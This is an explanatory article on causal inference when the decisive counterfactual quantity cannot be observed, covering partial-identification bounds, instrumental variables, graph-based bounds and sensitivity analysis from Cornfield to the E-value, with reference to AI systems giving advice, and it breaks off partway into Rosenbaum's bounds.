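# AI Advice When the Decisive Causal Quantity Can Never Be Observed

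## Why some causal quantities can never be observed

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as whether a drug cures a disease or a training course raises wages. An effect is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe the second. Researchers fill the gap with assumptions. Often the assumptions are solid and the answer is clear. In other cases, several answers are consistent with the data and with every assumption a careful person would accept, and a larger data set would not rule any of them out.

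Econometricians and epidemiologists have built tools for those cases. These let an analyst work out the range of answers that remain possible, calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion, and choose an action while the answer is still uncertain. AI systems face the same cases whenever someone asks them whether to take a medicine or adopt a policy.

### One person, two outcomes

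The usual notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 thesis on experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to studies without randomisation. A person who can either take a treatment or not has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). We observe only the outcome of the option the person took. The other is the counterfactual outcome, which we can never observe.

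A textbook chapter, *Problem of causal inference*, describes an invented patient, Joyce, who would live four more years on standard treatment but only one after a new surgery. Her doctors give her the standard treatment and see her live four years, but they never learn that the surgery would have shortened her life by three years. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Because nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, nobody can observe the effect on that unit.

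Trying one option and then the other can sometimes substitute for observing both at once. A person who flicks a light switch feels sure of both outcomes, lit and dark. Holland pointed out that this confidence depends on assuming that the room behaves the same way from one moment to the next. If the light had been going on and off by itself beforehand, the person would no longer feel sure. Holland contrasts this with a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and cannot then spend the same year on the old one. Most questions on which people want advice are more like the child's case than the light switch. A patient who takes a drug in March and stops in June is three months older by then, and may have got better anyway.

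Researchers can instead study the average treatment effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over the whole population. The two means can come from different people, so researchers can often estimate the difference even though they never observe it in any one person. But Holland warned that when effects vary widely between people, the average may be irrelevant to the person asking for advice, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

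### Two missing averages

In a hypothetical population, 40% of people took a treatment, and 70% of them recovered. Of the 60% who did not take it, 50% recovered. The raw difference is 20 percentage points in the treatment's favour.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, split each mean outcome into a part that researchers can see and a part that they cannot. Applied to these numbers, the split gives:

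- recovery if everyone were treated = 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × b
- recovery if no one were treated = 0.4 × a + 0.6 × 0.50

The two missing averages are a, the share of takers who would have recovered without the treatment, and b, the share of non-takers who would have recovered with it. Subtracting one line from the other gives an average treatment effect of 0.6b − 0.4a − 0.02, and no record in the data bears directly on a or b. Three invented worlds show how much the effect depends on them.

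| World | a: takers, had they gone without | b: non-takers, had they taken it | Recovery if all treated | Recovery if none treated | Average treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment helps | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
| Treatment does nothing | 70% | 50% | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Treatment harms | 80% | 40% | 52% | 62% | −10 points |

All three worlds produce exactly the same data.

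### A cause that nobody recorded

Ordinary circumstances can produce the middle row. Suppose the illness has a mild form, with an 80% recovery rate, and a severe form, with a 40% recovery rate, and treatment changes neither rate. Suppose also that people with mild cases feel well enough to seek treatment, so that 75% of takers have the mild form but only 25% of non-takers do. Then 70% of takers and 50% of non-takers recover, even though the treatment has no effect.

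Severity is an unmeasured confounder here, meaning that it affects both treatment and outcome but is missing from the data. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting bias for the simple case in which the hidden cause shifts both potential outcomes by the same amount. The bias is the hidden cause's effect on the outcome multiplied by how much that cause differs between the two groups, and the raw difference is the true effect plus this bias. Mild illness raises recovery by 40 percentage points, and takers are 50 points more likely to have mild illness, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which is the whole raw difference.

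The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sends harder questions to its larger language model and easier ones to a smaller model. The harder questions can lower the larger model's average results in the logs, so anyone who compares the averages may wrongly conclude that the larger model is worse.

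The problem in the example would disappear if the data included severity and there were no other unrecorded common cause. An analyst would find that 80% of mild patients and 40% of severe patients recovered, whether or not they took the treatment, and would conclude that the treatment does nothing. Jung and colleagues built a benchmark for causal estimators around this point. They keep each simulated world fixed and change only which variables the estimator receives. The data determine the effect when those variables include the confounder, but Jung and colleagues don't claim that this holds when the estimator receives only the background variables, the treatment and the outcome.

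A hidden common cause is unobservable in a weaker sense than a counterfactual outcome. Sometimes it went unrecorded because a form had no box for it. Sometimes no instrument measures it (a patient's determination to get well, for example), or the time for measuring it has passed. An analyst usually cannot tell from the data whether such a cause exists. Duarte (2026) stresses in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* that every causal research design rests on assumptions that data alone cannot fully verify. For studies without randomisation, the assumption is typically that there is no hidden common cause.

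If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, the decision does not depend on severity or anything else about the patient. The untreated group's average outcome can then be used to estimate what the treated group's average would have been without treatment, and vice versa. Dominitz and Manski add that this holds for ideal trials, which are rare. In real trials, some patients ignore their assignment and others drop out before their outcomes are recorded.

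### What a perfect trial leaves open

If half the patients in each group of a flawless trial recover, the treatment may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, because each patient is in only one group and the trial can reveal only one of that patient's two outcomes, Y(1) with treatment or Y(0) without it.

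We can never observe the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes, meaning the shares of people who would recover either way, only with treatment, only without it, or in neither case. A trial measures how many people recover under each treatment, but not how many belong to each of these four groups. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even a randomised trial cannot determine the exact share of people whom a treatment makes worse off.

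There are narrow exceptions. If researchers could measure some trait that accounted for everything connecting a person's two outcomes, they could reconstruct the combinations from the totals. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) proves that no such trait can exist in many causal models. Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, instead look for a background characteristic, such as weight in a trial of a diabetes drug, that predicts how patients fare untreated but, once that outcome is known, doesn't help predict how they fare treated. Each weight group then supplies one equation in the same two unknowns, and two groups are enough to solve for them. Shahn and Madigan argue that the condition could hold exactly only in unusual settings.

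Some statisticians would rather not ask about counterfactuals at all. The review *Causal Inference* (2017) cites Philip Dawid, who argued in 2000 for a causal inference without counterfactuals, based on decisions and what people can observe. This objection is strongest against the joint distribution of potential outcomes and much weaker against the average treatment effect, which a trial can test.

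### Why more data does not help

Two quite different kinds of ignorance affect the running example, and they respond differently to effort.

Sampling error arises because researchers see only some of the population. With enough time and money, they can make it as small as they like by taking larger samples. In a random sample of 1,000 people, with 400 takers and 600 non-takers, the raw difference of 20 points has a margin of error of about 6 points either way at the usual 95% level. The margin falls to about 0.6 points with 100,000 people and about 0.06 with 10 million.

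A larger sample does not reveal the missing averages. In the sample of 1,000, all 400 takers lack an untreated outcome and all 600 non-takers lack a treated one. In the sample of 10 million, the same is true of all 4 million takers and 6 million non-takers. Each additional person has one observed outcome and one hidden one, so exactly half of the potential outcomes are missing at any sample size. The larger sample estimates the raw difference more precisely, but the raw difference is not the causal quantity in question.

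An identification problem is one that would remain even with unlimited data. In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated such problems from sampling error. He proposed imagining full knowledge of the distribution behind the data, then looking for places where "inference even from an infinite number of observations is suspect" (quoted in Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*). Manski writes that such problems call for better data rather than more of the same. Frauen and colleagues give an example from AI development. If developers score their system with an automated judge that favours long answers, and they have no unbiased human ratings, judging another million answers only makes the biased estimate more precise.

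Three terms follow from Koopmans's thought experiment. A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data and the stated assumptions fix it at a single value. It is partially identified if they rule out some values but leave more than one. The identified set consists of every value compatible with the data and the assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) calls these values observationally equivalent, meaning that each could have generated the same data.

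Whether a quantity is identified therefore depends on the quantity, the data and the analyst's assumptions. In the running example, the recovery rate among takers is point-identified at 70%. Without further assumptions, the average treatment effect is only partially identified and could lie anywhere from −42 to +58 points. If the analyst also assumes that takers and non-takers would have fared alike under the same treatment, the effect is point-identified at +20 points from the same data.

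### The advisor's problem

Suppose someone from this population asks an advisor, human or machine, whether to take the treatment. If only recovery matters, and not cost or side effects, the treatment is worth taking on average when 0.6b is larger than 0.4a + 0.02. The advisor knows neither a nor b. An advisor who says that treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 points has in effect assumed that a is 50% and b is 70%, perhaps without noticing.

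The useful comparison also depends on who is asking. It is between 70% and the missing average a for someone much like the people who already take the treatment, and between the missing average b and 50% for someone much like those who go without.

This uncertainty differs from that of a language model that cannot recall the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. That dose is printed on a leaflet, so a search or a pharmacist could settle the matter, and the model's developers can test it on a thousand such questions and count how many answers match the leaflets. No such source exists for a and b. A model that searched every document about this population would find the 40%, the 70% and the 50%, but still could not determine a or b. Its guess might be close to the truth, but nobody could tell from these data whether it was.

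A new randomised trial, where ethical and affordable, could establish the average effect for people who ask later, but today's patient could not learn from it how the option they didn't choose would have turned out.

Dominitz and Manski go further and doubt that AI systems of the current type will do better than people here. They argue first that computing power cannot extract a missing outcome from data that lack it, which is a matter of logic and applies to any advisor, however capable. Their second, weaker argument is a forecast that machines will be no better than people at finding credible assumptions. It rests largely on their reading of published machine-learning work, which mostly fills gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. A capable system might well do more, such as notice an overlooked data set or design a trial that nobody had thought to run. Either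 would bring in new information, but until some arrives, the three worlds in the table remain equally consistent with everything the advisor can see.

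## What data and weak assumptions imply: bounds on a causal effect

The missing averages a and b in the running example are shares of people, so each lies between 0 and 1. This alone bounds the average treatment effect, without any assumption about why people take the treatment.

The economist Charles Manski developed this idea in the late 1980s. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988) applies it to a survey of 106 homeless men in Minneapolis. Six months after the first interviews, the interviewers could find only 64 of the men, of whom 21 had left homelessness. If none of the 42 missing men had left, the share for the whole group was 20%, and if all of them had, it was 59%. The true share had to lie between those figures, whatever the reason the men were missing. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989) applies the same reasoning to treatments, where the missing answers are counterfactual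 outcomes.

### Bounds with no assumptions

The earlier split of each mean outcome into a visible part and a missing part is a case of the law of iterated expectations: the mean of a whole population is the mean of its groups' means, weighted by the size of each group. Write D = 1 for people who took the treatment and D = 0 for people who did not. Then

- E[Y(1)] = E[Y(1) | D = 1] × P(D = 1) + E[Y(1) | D = 0] × P(D = 0)
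- E[Y(0)] = E[Y(0) | D = 1] × P(D = 1) + E[Y(0) | D = 0] × P(D = 0)

The data contain everything on the right except E[Y(1) | D = 0], which is b, and E[Y(0) | D = 1], which is a. Putting in the numbers gives:

- recovery if everyone were treated = 0.28 + 0.6b, which runs from 0.28 (b = 0) to 0.88 (b = 1)
- recovery if no one were treated = 0.4a + 0.30, which runs from 0.30 (a = 0) to 0.70 (a = 1)

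The effect is lowest if we assume the worst case for treatment and the best case for no treatment, which gives 0.28 − 0.70 = −0.42. It is highest under the opposite assumptions, which give 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58. Both combinations are possible because a and b describe different people and nothing in the data links the two values. The bounds of −42 and +58 points are therefore sharp.

The effect reaches its upper bound of +58 points if the treatment caused every recovery among those who took it (28% of the population) and would have cured everyone who went without it and stayed ill (30%). It reaches its lower bound of −42 points if everyone who took the treatment and stayed ill (12%) would have recovered without it, and everyone who recovered without it (30%) would have stayed ill with it.

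For a yes-or-no outcome, the distance between these bounds is always 1, or 100 percentage points. Not knowing b adds the non-takers' share of the population to the width, not knowing a adds the takers' share, and the two shares sum to 1. Without any data the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to +1, so the data cut the possible range in half, as Manski (1992) notes in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*. A larger sample would estimate the endpoints more precisely but leave them 100 points apart.

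These bounds also never determine the sign of the effect. Whatever the data, each person's hidden outcome might equal the observed one, in which case the treatment changes nothing for anyone, so zero is always in the identified set. The bounds also include zero for the narrower comparisons that matter to someone asking for advice. Among people like the takers, the average effect is 0.70 − a, which ranges from −30 to +70 points. Among people like the non-takers, it is b − 0.50, which ranges from −50 to +50 points.

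These bounds require the outcome to have a known minimum and maximum. Income has no obvious maximum, so data alone put no upper limit on the mean income of people whose incomes are missing. Manski points out that an analyst can still bound the share of people who earn less than some chosen amount, because each person either does or doesn't. A few enormous missing incomes could raise the mean by any amount but would change that share only slightly.

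### Adding assumptions one at a time

Suppose first that the treatment never harms anyone, so everyone who would recover without it would also recover with it. Economists call this monotone treatment response. The 30% of takers who stayed ill would then also have stayed ill without the treatment, so a is at most 70%. The 50% of non-takers who recovered would also have recovered with it, so b is at least 50%. The effect now lies between 0 and +58 points.

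The sign of the effect comes from the assumption. *Causal null hypotheses of sustained treatment strategies* makes this point about trials and similar designs, where adding the assumption identifies the direction of an effect "tautologically". The assumption is also demanding because it must hold for every person. Manski suggested that it might be reasonable for the life-span of cancer patients who receive chemotherapy instead of a placebo. But one patient who dies early from side effects would make it false, and no one could ever confirm which patient that was.

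Another assumption, monotone treatment selection, is that takers would do at least as well as non-takers under either option, perhaps because they are healthier to begin with. This fits the earlier story in which people with mild illness are more likely to seek treatment. The assumption implies that a is at least 50% and b is at most 70%, so the effect is between −42 and +20 points. The upper bound is now the raw difference of 20 points.

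If both assumptions hold, a and b each lie between 50% and 70%, and the effect lies between 0 and +20 points. The data would have contradicted the assumptions if takers had recovered less often than non-takers, because no value of b could then have satisfied both. The assumptions pass this check in the example, but that supports them only weakly, because many false pairs of assumptions would pass it too.

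An analyst who is unwilling to say which group is healthier may still be willing to assume a limit on how much the groups differ, which is called a bounded-variation assumption. Suppose that under each option, the recovery rates of takers and non-takers would differ by no more than d. Then b lies within d of 70%, a lies within d of 50%, and the effect lies in [0.20 − d, 0.20 + d]. This formula holds only for d up to 0.30, because beyond that the upper limit on b would pass 100%. Dominitz and Manski give an example from election polls, where an analyst assumes a limit on how far the preferences of people who ignored the poll differ from those of people who answered.

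In the running example, a limit of 10 points gives an effect between +10 and +30, and at a limit of 20 points the interval reaches zero. The story about mild and severe illness produces a gap of 20 points under both options, so it was just enough to explain away the raw difference. Other methods put the limit on the strength of the hidden confounder instead of on the gap between the groups.

| Assumption | a: takers, had they gone without | b: non-takers, had they taken it | Average treatment effect |
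|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | −42 to +58 points |
| Treatment never harms anyone | 0 to 70% | 50 to 100% | 0 to +58 |
| Takers would do at least as well as non-takers under either option | 50 to 100% | 0 to 70% | −42 to +20 |
| Both of the above | 50 to 70% | 50 to 70% | 0 to +20 |
| Groups differ by at most 10 points under each option | 40 to 60% | 60 to 80% | +10 to +30 |
| Groups would fare exactly alike | 50% | 70% | +20 |

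Some assumptions that sound favourable to a treatment do little to show that it helps. One that Manski mentions is that everyone already receives whichever option is better for them. Takers who stayed ill would then have stayed ill without the treatment, and non-takers who stayed ill would have stayed ill with it, so a is at most 70% and b at most 50%. The effect therefore lies between −30 and +28 points. If patients already choose perfectly, giving everyone the treatment could make the average outcome worse.

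### Using an instrument

An instrument is something that changes how many people take a treatment, affects the outcome only through that treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. A randomised invitation is the usual example.

In a variant of the running example, a clinic invites a random half of the population to take the treatment. In the invited half, 60% take it, compared with 20% in the uninvited half. In both halves, 70% of takers and 50% of non-takers recover. Pooling the halves gives the original figures, so the invitation adds information without changing what was already known.

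Because the split was random, the share who would recover if everyone were treated is the same in both halves, and so is the share who would recover if no one were treated. Each half has its own no-assumption bounds on each share, and Manski's method keeps only the values that fall inside both.

| | Bounds from invited half | Bounds from uninvited half | Values inside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery if all treated | 42 to 82% | 14 to 94% | 42 to 82% |
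| Recovery if none treated | 20 to 80% | 40 to 60% | 40 to 60% |

The effect now lies between −18 and +42 points, a range 60 points wide instead of 100. We can rule out the harmful world described earlier, in which 62% of people would recover if no one were treated, although other worlds with an average effect of −10 points remain possible. We can also rule out the story in which the treatment changes nobody's outcome. Overall recovery was 62% in the invited half and 54% in the uninvited half, and an invitation that works only through the treatment could not produce that gap if the story were true. The average effect could still be zero if the treatment helps some people and harms as many others.

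Assumptions can also reinforce one another. If the treatment never harms anyone and the invitation is a valid instrument, the effect lies between +8 and +42 points. The direction again comes from the no-harm assumption, but the minimum of 8 points comes from the data, as the gap in recovery between the two halves.

In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (1994) developed a systematic way to find the tightest bounds such a design allows. They sort people into types by how they would respond to the invitation and to the treatment. There are four possible responses to the invitation: take the treatment regardless, take it only if invited, take it only if not invited, or never take it. There are also four possible responses to the treatment: recover regardless, recover only with it, recover only without it, or never recover. Combining these gives sixteen types, and the unknowns are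 the shares of the population in each type.

The calculation then goes as follows.

1. The sixteen shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
2. The data supply eight known proportions, four in each half of the population (treated or not, recovered or not). Each is the sum of the types that would produce it. In the variant above, 20% of the invited half went untreated and recovered. These people must belong to one of the four types who decline when invited and recover without treatment.
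3. The average treatment effect is the total share of people who recover only with the treatment, minus the total share who recover only without it.
4. A computer searches all the combinations of shares that satisfy steps 1 and 2 for the smallest and largest values of the effect.

Every expression here is a sum with fixed weights, so the search is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. For this design, Balke and Pearl also derived formulas for the bounds. The lower bound is the largest of eight expressions in the observed proportions, and the upper bound is the smallest of eight others. *IV-ICL* (2026) sets out these formulas and trains a neural network to output such bounds.

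For the invited and uninvited halves, the linear program gives bounds of −18 and +42 points, the same as Manski's method. With other data its bounds can be narrower, which is why Balke and Pearl wrote that Manski's were not tight. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* calls Manski's bounds tight, but the two statements are compatible because they concern different assumptions. Manski assumed only that the average potential outcomes were the same in both halves. Balke and Pearl made the stronger assumption that the whole mix of types was the same, which is justified when the invitation is randomised.

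With an instrument, background characteristics such as age can narrow these bounds further. The expression that sets the limit may differ between age groups, so computing the bounds within each group and averaging them can give a tighter interval. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) shows that the gain can be substantial. The same averaging leaves the no-assumption bounds unchanged.

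Using an instrument requires assumptions, and the data can confirm only some of them. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials*, which concerns a trial of bowel-cancer screening, lists the conditions. An analyst can verify from the data that the invitation changed how many people took the treatment, but not that it had no other effect on health. If the clinic's letter also advised people to rest and drink more water, the calculation above would attribute the benefits of that advice to the treatment. Sometimes the data do reveal a bad instrument, as when the bounds from the two halves don't overlap, but an instrument can also be bad without any sign of it in the data.

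### Computing bounds from a causal graph

Balke and Pearl's calculation is for one causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In this graph, the invitation affects the treatment, the treatment affects the outcome, and a hidden cause affects both treatment and outcome. The same method works for other graphs. The analyst lists the ways each variable could respond to its causes, writes the data as equations in the unknown shares of the population that respond in each way, and searches for the smallest and largest values of the quantity in question that are consistent with those equations.

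Larger graphs are harder to handle because the number of types increases exponentially and the equations may stop being linear. If two hidden causes are independent of each other, the share of people with a given combination is one unknown multiplied by another. Balke and Pearl had already warned that the search may then stop at a point that is only a local minimum or maximum, which would make the bounds false.

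Alexis Bellot addressed the second difficulty in November 2026. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, proves exactly when a single linear program gives sharp bounds. The theorem covers variables with finitely many values, in graphs where each linked group of confounded variables has at most two hidden causes. The user can check three conditions by looking at the graph and the question:

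- Any group that the question does not involve must be flexible enough to reproduce every data set that the graph permits for it.
- Any group that the question does involve must have one hidden cause, or two of which one reaches every variable in the group that has an arrow pointing into it.
- The question must not multiply unknown shares from different groups together.

In one of Bellot's examples, a treatment affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable, and a hidden cause affects both the treatment and the intermediate variable. If the hidden cause does not also affect the outcome directly, the average effect lies between −8 and +12 points. If it does, the same data are consistent with anything from −48 to +52. Leaving that one arrow out of the graph therefore narrows the range by four-fifths. Without that arrow, the problem is still no longer linear if the question is how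 many people would have a good outcome only with treatment, because this involves both potential outcomes of the same person at once and so breaks the third condition.

Bellot's software package, partialid, automates the procedure. The user supplies the data, the question and a list of assumptions, and receives an interval with a flag showing whether it is certified as sharp. In one job-training table, the share of people who would be employed if everyone were trained lies between 35% and 85%, with no assumption beyond the order of events. Assuming that training never harms anyone's prospects raises the lower bound to 55%. Adding the assumption that trainees would do at least as well as others, whether both groups were trained or neither was, reduces the upper bound to 70%. If the assumptions contradict the data, the package reports that no solution exists.

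An AI system with access to such a package could quickly work out the consequences of any assumptions a user proposed, without algebra mistakes. Deciding which arrows belong in the graph would still take knowledge of the illness, the clinic and its patients.

### The law of decreasing credibility

Manski described the trade-off behind these calculations in 2003. His law of decreasing credibility, which Dominitz and Manski quote, reads: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

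Part of the law is simple logic. Two assumptions cannot be more likely to hold together than either is to hold alone, so adding an assumption cannot raise the chance that all of them hold. The law is less useful for comparing assumptions when neither includes the other. It doesn't rank "the treatment never harms anyone" against "takers are healthier", or specify how much credibility a narrower interval is worth, so analysts have to judge both case by case.

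In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) calls this a dilemma, since stronger assumptions give more powerful but less credible conclusions. He and Dominitz use "incredible certitude" for research that escapes the dilemma by adopting strong assumptions that lack credibility. In the running example, that would mean reporting the +20 points from the last row of the assumptions table and leaving out the rows above it.

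Manski also criticises researchers who "sacrifice relevance for certitude" by answering a different question that needs no bounds. With the randomised invitation, many would report the local average treatment effect, meaning the average effect among people who take the treatment only if invited. If nobody takes it only when not invited, these people are 40% of the population. The 8-point gap between the halves must come entirely from them, so their average effect is 8/40, or 20 points. But this figure leaves out the other 60% of people, and no one can tell from the records exactly who belongs to the 40%.

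The criticism seems too strong for some decisions. A clinic deciding whether to send more invitations wants to know about precisely the people an invitation would sway. The criticism is much more convincing for a patient who is deciding whether to take the treatment and cannot know which group they are in. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (Locher, Richardson and Stensrud, 2026) adds that the assumption that nobody would take the treatment only if they were not invited concerns what the same person would do with and without an invitation. No experiment can observe both, whereas a future experiment could in principle test a claim about the average effect in the whole population.

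### Are wide bounds useless?

The tutorial *Introduction to Partial Identification* calls a set of no-assumption bounds with a width of 1 "useless for policy". Many researchers seem to agree. Locher and colleagues cite a survey that found no use of bounds in more than 300 instrumental-variable studies from leading journals of epidemiology, medicine, political science and economics. Some of this neglect may have more practical causes. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, a bachelor's thesis that compares bounding algorithms in thousands of simulations, blames scattered methods, a lack of practical guidance and too little usable software.

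No-assumption bounds on an average effect always include zero, so they cannot show which option is better. Someone who has to choose needs either further assumptions or a rule for acting without them.

But reporting a single number instead of the bounds does not remove the uncertainty. In the running example, only the assumption that takers and non-takers would have fared alike narrows an interval 100 points wide to a single value of +20. A patient who hears only the single value cannot know that it depends on this assumption, and the data would not reveal whether the assumption is wrong. As Manski observed, if a researcher believes that the groups are comparable, "no data can persuade him that he is wrong."

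Wide bounds can also show which possibility someone would have to rule out to reach a conclusion. Locher and colleagues reanalysed a trial that invited women with very dense breast tissue to have an extra MRI scan. Of those invited, 41% did not take up the invitation. The bounds on the scan's effect on breast cancer incidence ran from a fall of 0.45 percentage points to a rise of 40.2. The upper end is absurd because it requires that nearly every woman who went without the scan would have developed cancer if she had had it. On the trial's figures, the average effect is a reduction unless scanning would have raised incidence among those women by more than about 0.6 points. A doctor can argue about whether such a rise is plausible more easily than about an interval 40 points wide.

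Bounds are sometimes informative enough to challenge an accepted result. Earlier studies that assumed no unmeasured confounding found that right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to take measurements, increased deaths within 30 days among intensive-care patients. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a reanalysis by Bhattacharya and colleagues that allowed for any amount of unmeasured confounding. Their bounds pointed to either no effect or fewer deaths. That conclusion relied on an instrumental variable, so it is only as credible as the claim that this variable affected survival solely through the procedure.

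## How strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the answer

The no-assumption bounds allow for a hidden cause of any strength. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on that strength and shows how the conclusion changes as the limit rises. It began in the 1950s with an argument about cigarettes.

### Smoking and the hidden gene

By 1958, nineteen investigations had found an association between smoking and lung cancer. None was a randomised experiment, because researchers could not assign people to smoke. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had championed randomisation in agriculture, thought this left the question open. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) suggested that a person's genes might lead them both to smoke and to develop cancer. He claimed only that this was worth investigating. He had some evidence that genes influence smoking, since 51% of fraternal twin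 pairs differed clearly in their smoking habits, compared with 24% of identical pairs (Schield, 1999, *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*).

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered with algebra. Suppose that smoking does nothing and a hidden trait accounts for the whole association. Let p₁ be the share of smokers with the trait, p₀ the share of non-smokers with it, and k the number of times it multiplies the risk of cancer. The risk ratio, meaning the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk, is then

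RR = (p₁k + 1 − p₁) / (p₀k + 1 − p₀)

Poole (2010), in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, shows how Cornfield's group rearranged this:

p₁/p₀ = RR + ((1 − p₀)RR − (1 − p₁)) / (p₀k)

The trait is more common among smokers and RR is above 1, so the last term is positive and p₁/p₀ must be larger than RR. The reason is that if only people with the trait got the disease, smokers would get it at exactly p₁/p₀ times the rate of nonsmokers. Any weaker link between trait and disease would produce a smaller ratio.

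Cornfield's group took the risk among cigarette smokers to be nine times that of non-smokers. To explain this difference, the hidden trait would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, more than 90% of smokers would need to have it. If more than one in nine non-smokers had it, it could not explain the difference even if every smoker had it. The group wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

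Researchers looked for a hidden cause, which would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. In one study, the psychological trait most strongly linked to smoking was answering "very often" when asked about feeling like smashing things for no good reason. Poole reports that this answer was only 2.6 times as common among smokers. Schield also compares the required nine with a ratio of about two to one from Fisher's twin data. That comparison is weaker, because the twin data show that genes influence smoking but not how much more common any gene is among smokers.

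The inequality cannot prove that no such trait exists. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke argued in a 2009 commentary, which Schield quotes, that a ninefold risk makes likely candidates hard to think of but doesn't rule them out. After the inequality, though, a critic could no longer just mention hidden causes in general and had to propose one of a definite size.

Cornfield's group thought that only ratios were useful for this, but Poole shows that they were one step away from a similar result for differences. The bias formula from the first section multiplies the hidden cause's effect on the outcome by the gap in how common it is in the two groups. The effect cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so to explain the whole difference in risk, the gap must be at least as large as that difference. In one large study, smokers died of heart disease at only 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. Bad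 temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers, so it passes the ratio test. But 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers had it, and that gap of 1.2 points is smaller than the smokers' extra risk of dying from coronary disease, which was 1.3 points. Bad temper could not have explained all of that extra risk even if it had killed every man who had it. Poole suspects that overlooking this test delayed agreement on heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not flatly attribute to smoking until 1979.

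### The E-value

Cornfield's inequality restricts how unevenly the hidden cause is spread between the groups but lets its effect on the outcome be as large as you like. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding took both into account in the E-value, which they introduced in 2017. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, set out the formula behind it, which has two parameters:

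- T is the largest factor by which any level of the hidden cause is commoner among takers than among non-takers.
- O is the largest factor by which the hidden cause changes the probability of the outcome, among people with the same treatment.

A hidden cause with these strengths can inflate the risk ratio by at most

B = (T × O) / (T + O − 1)

so the true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by B. The E-value is the strength at which B equals the observed risk ratio when T and O are equal. Writing E for both gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

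E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the running example the risk ratio is 0.70/0.50 = 1.4, so the E-value is 1.4 + √0.56, or about 2.15. The ninefold risk from smoking has an E-value of about 17.5.

For a hidden cause to explain away the whole difference, the larger of T and O must be at least 2.15, but the other can be smaller. Severity of illness, in the story from the first section, is an example. Mild illness is three times as common among takers (75% against 25%) and doubles the chance of recovery (80% against 40%), so T is 3, O is 2 and B is 6/4 = 1.5. B is more than 1.4, and severity explains away the whole difference, even though O is below the E-value of 2.15. If O grows without limit, B approaches T, and the formula becomes Cornfield's inequality.

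B is also a worst case. Severity would inflate the risk ratio by the full factor of 1.5 only if every taker and a third of non-takers had mild illness. If 75% of takers and 25% of non-takers did, the factor would be 1.4. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* lists a 100% prevalence of the hidden cause among the treated as one of the strong assumptions in some E-value analyses. We need that assumption to claim that a hidden cause of exactly this strength would explain the result, but not to guarantee that weaker ones cannot.

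*The impossible confounder* applies this kind of reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines but uses a looser condition, under Cornfield's name, that T multiplied by O must be at least the observed risk ratio. For a ratio of 1.4, a hidden cause with both strengths equal to 1.2 passes, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, but B for those strengths is only 1.03. Any hidden cause that fails the looser condition is too weak, but so are many that pass it.

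### Limits on the odds of treatment

Two other methods limit only how strongly the hidden cause affects who gets the treatment. They let it predict the outcome perfectly.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed his bounds in the 1980s for studies that match each treated person with an untreated person who has the same recorded characteristics. His parameter Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which the odds of treatment can differ between the two people in a pair. If Γ is 1, each was equally likely to be the treated one. If Γ is 2, one may have had up to twice the other's odds, and so up to a 2/3 chance of being the treated one. In general, this chance is at most Γ/(1 + Γ).

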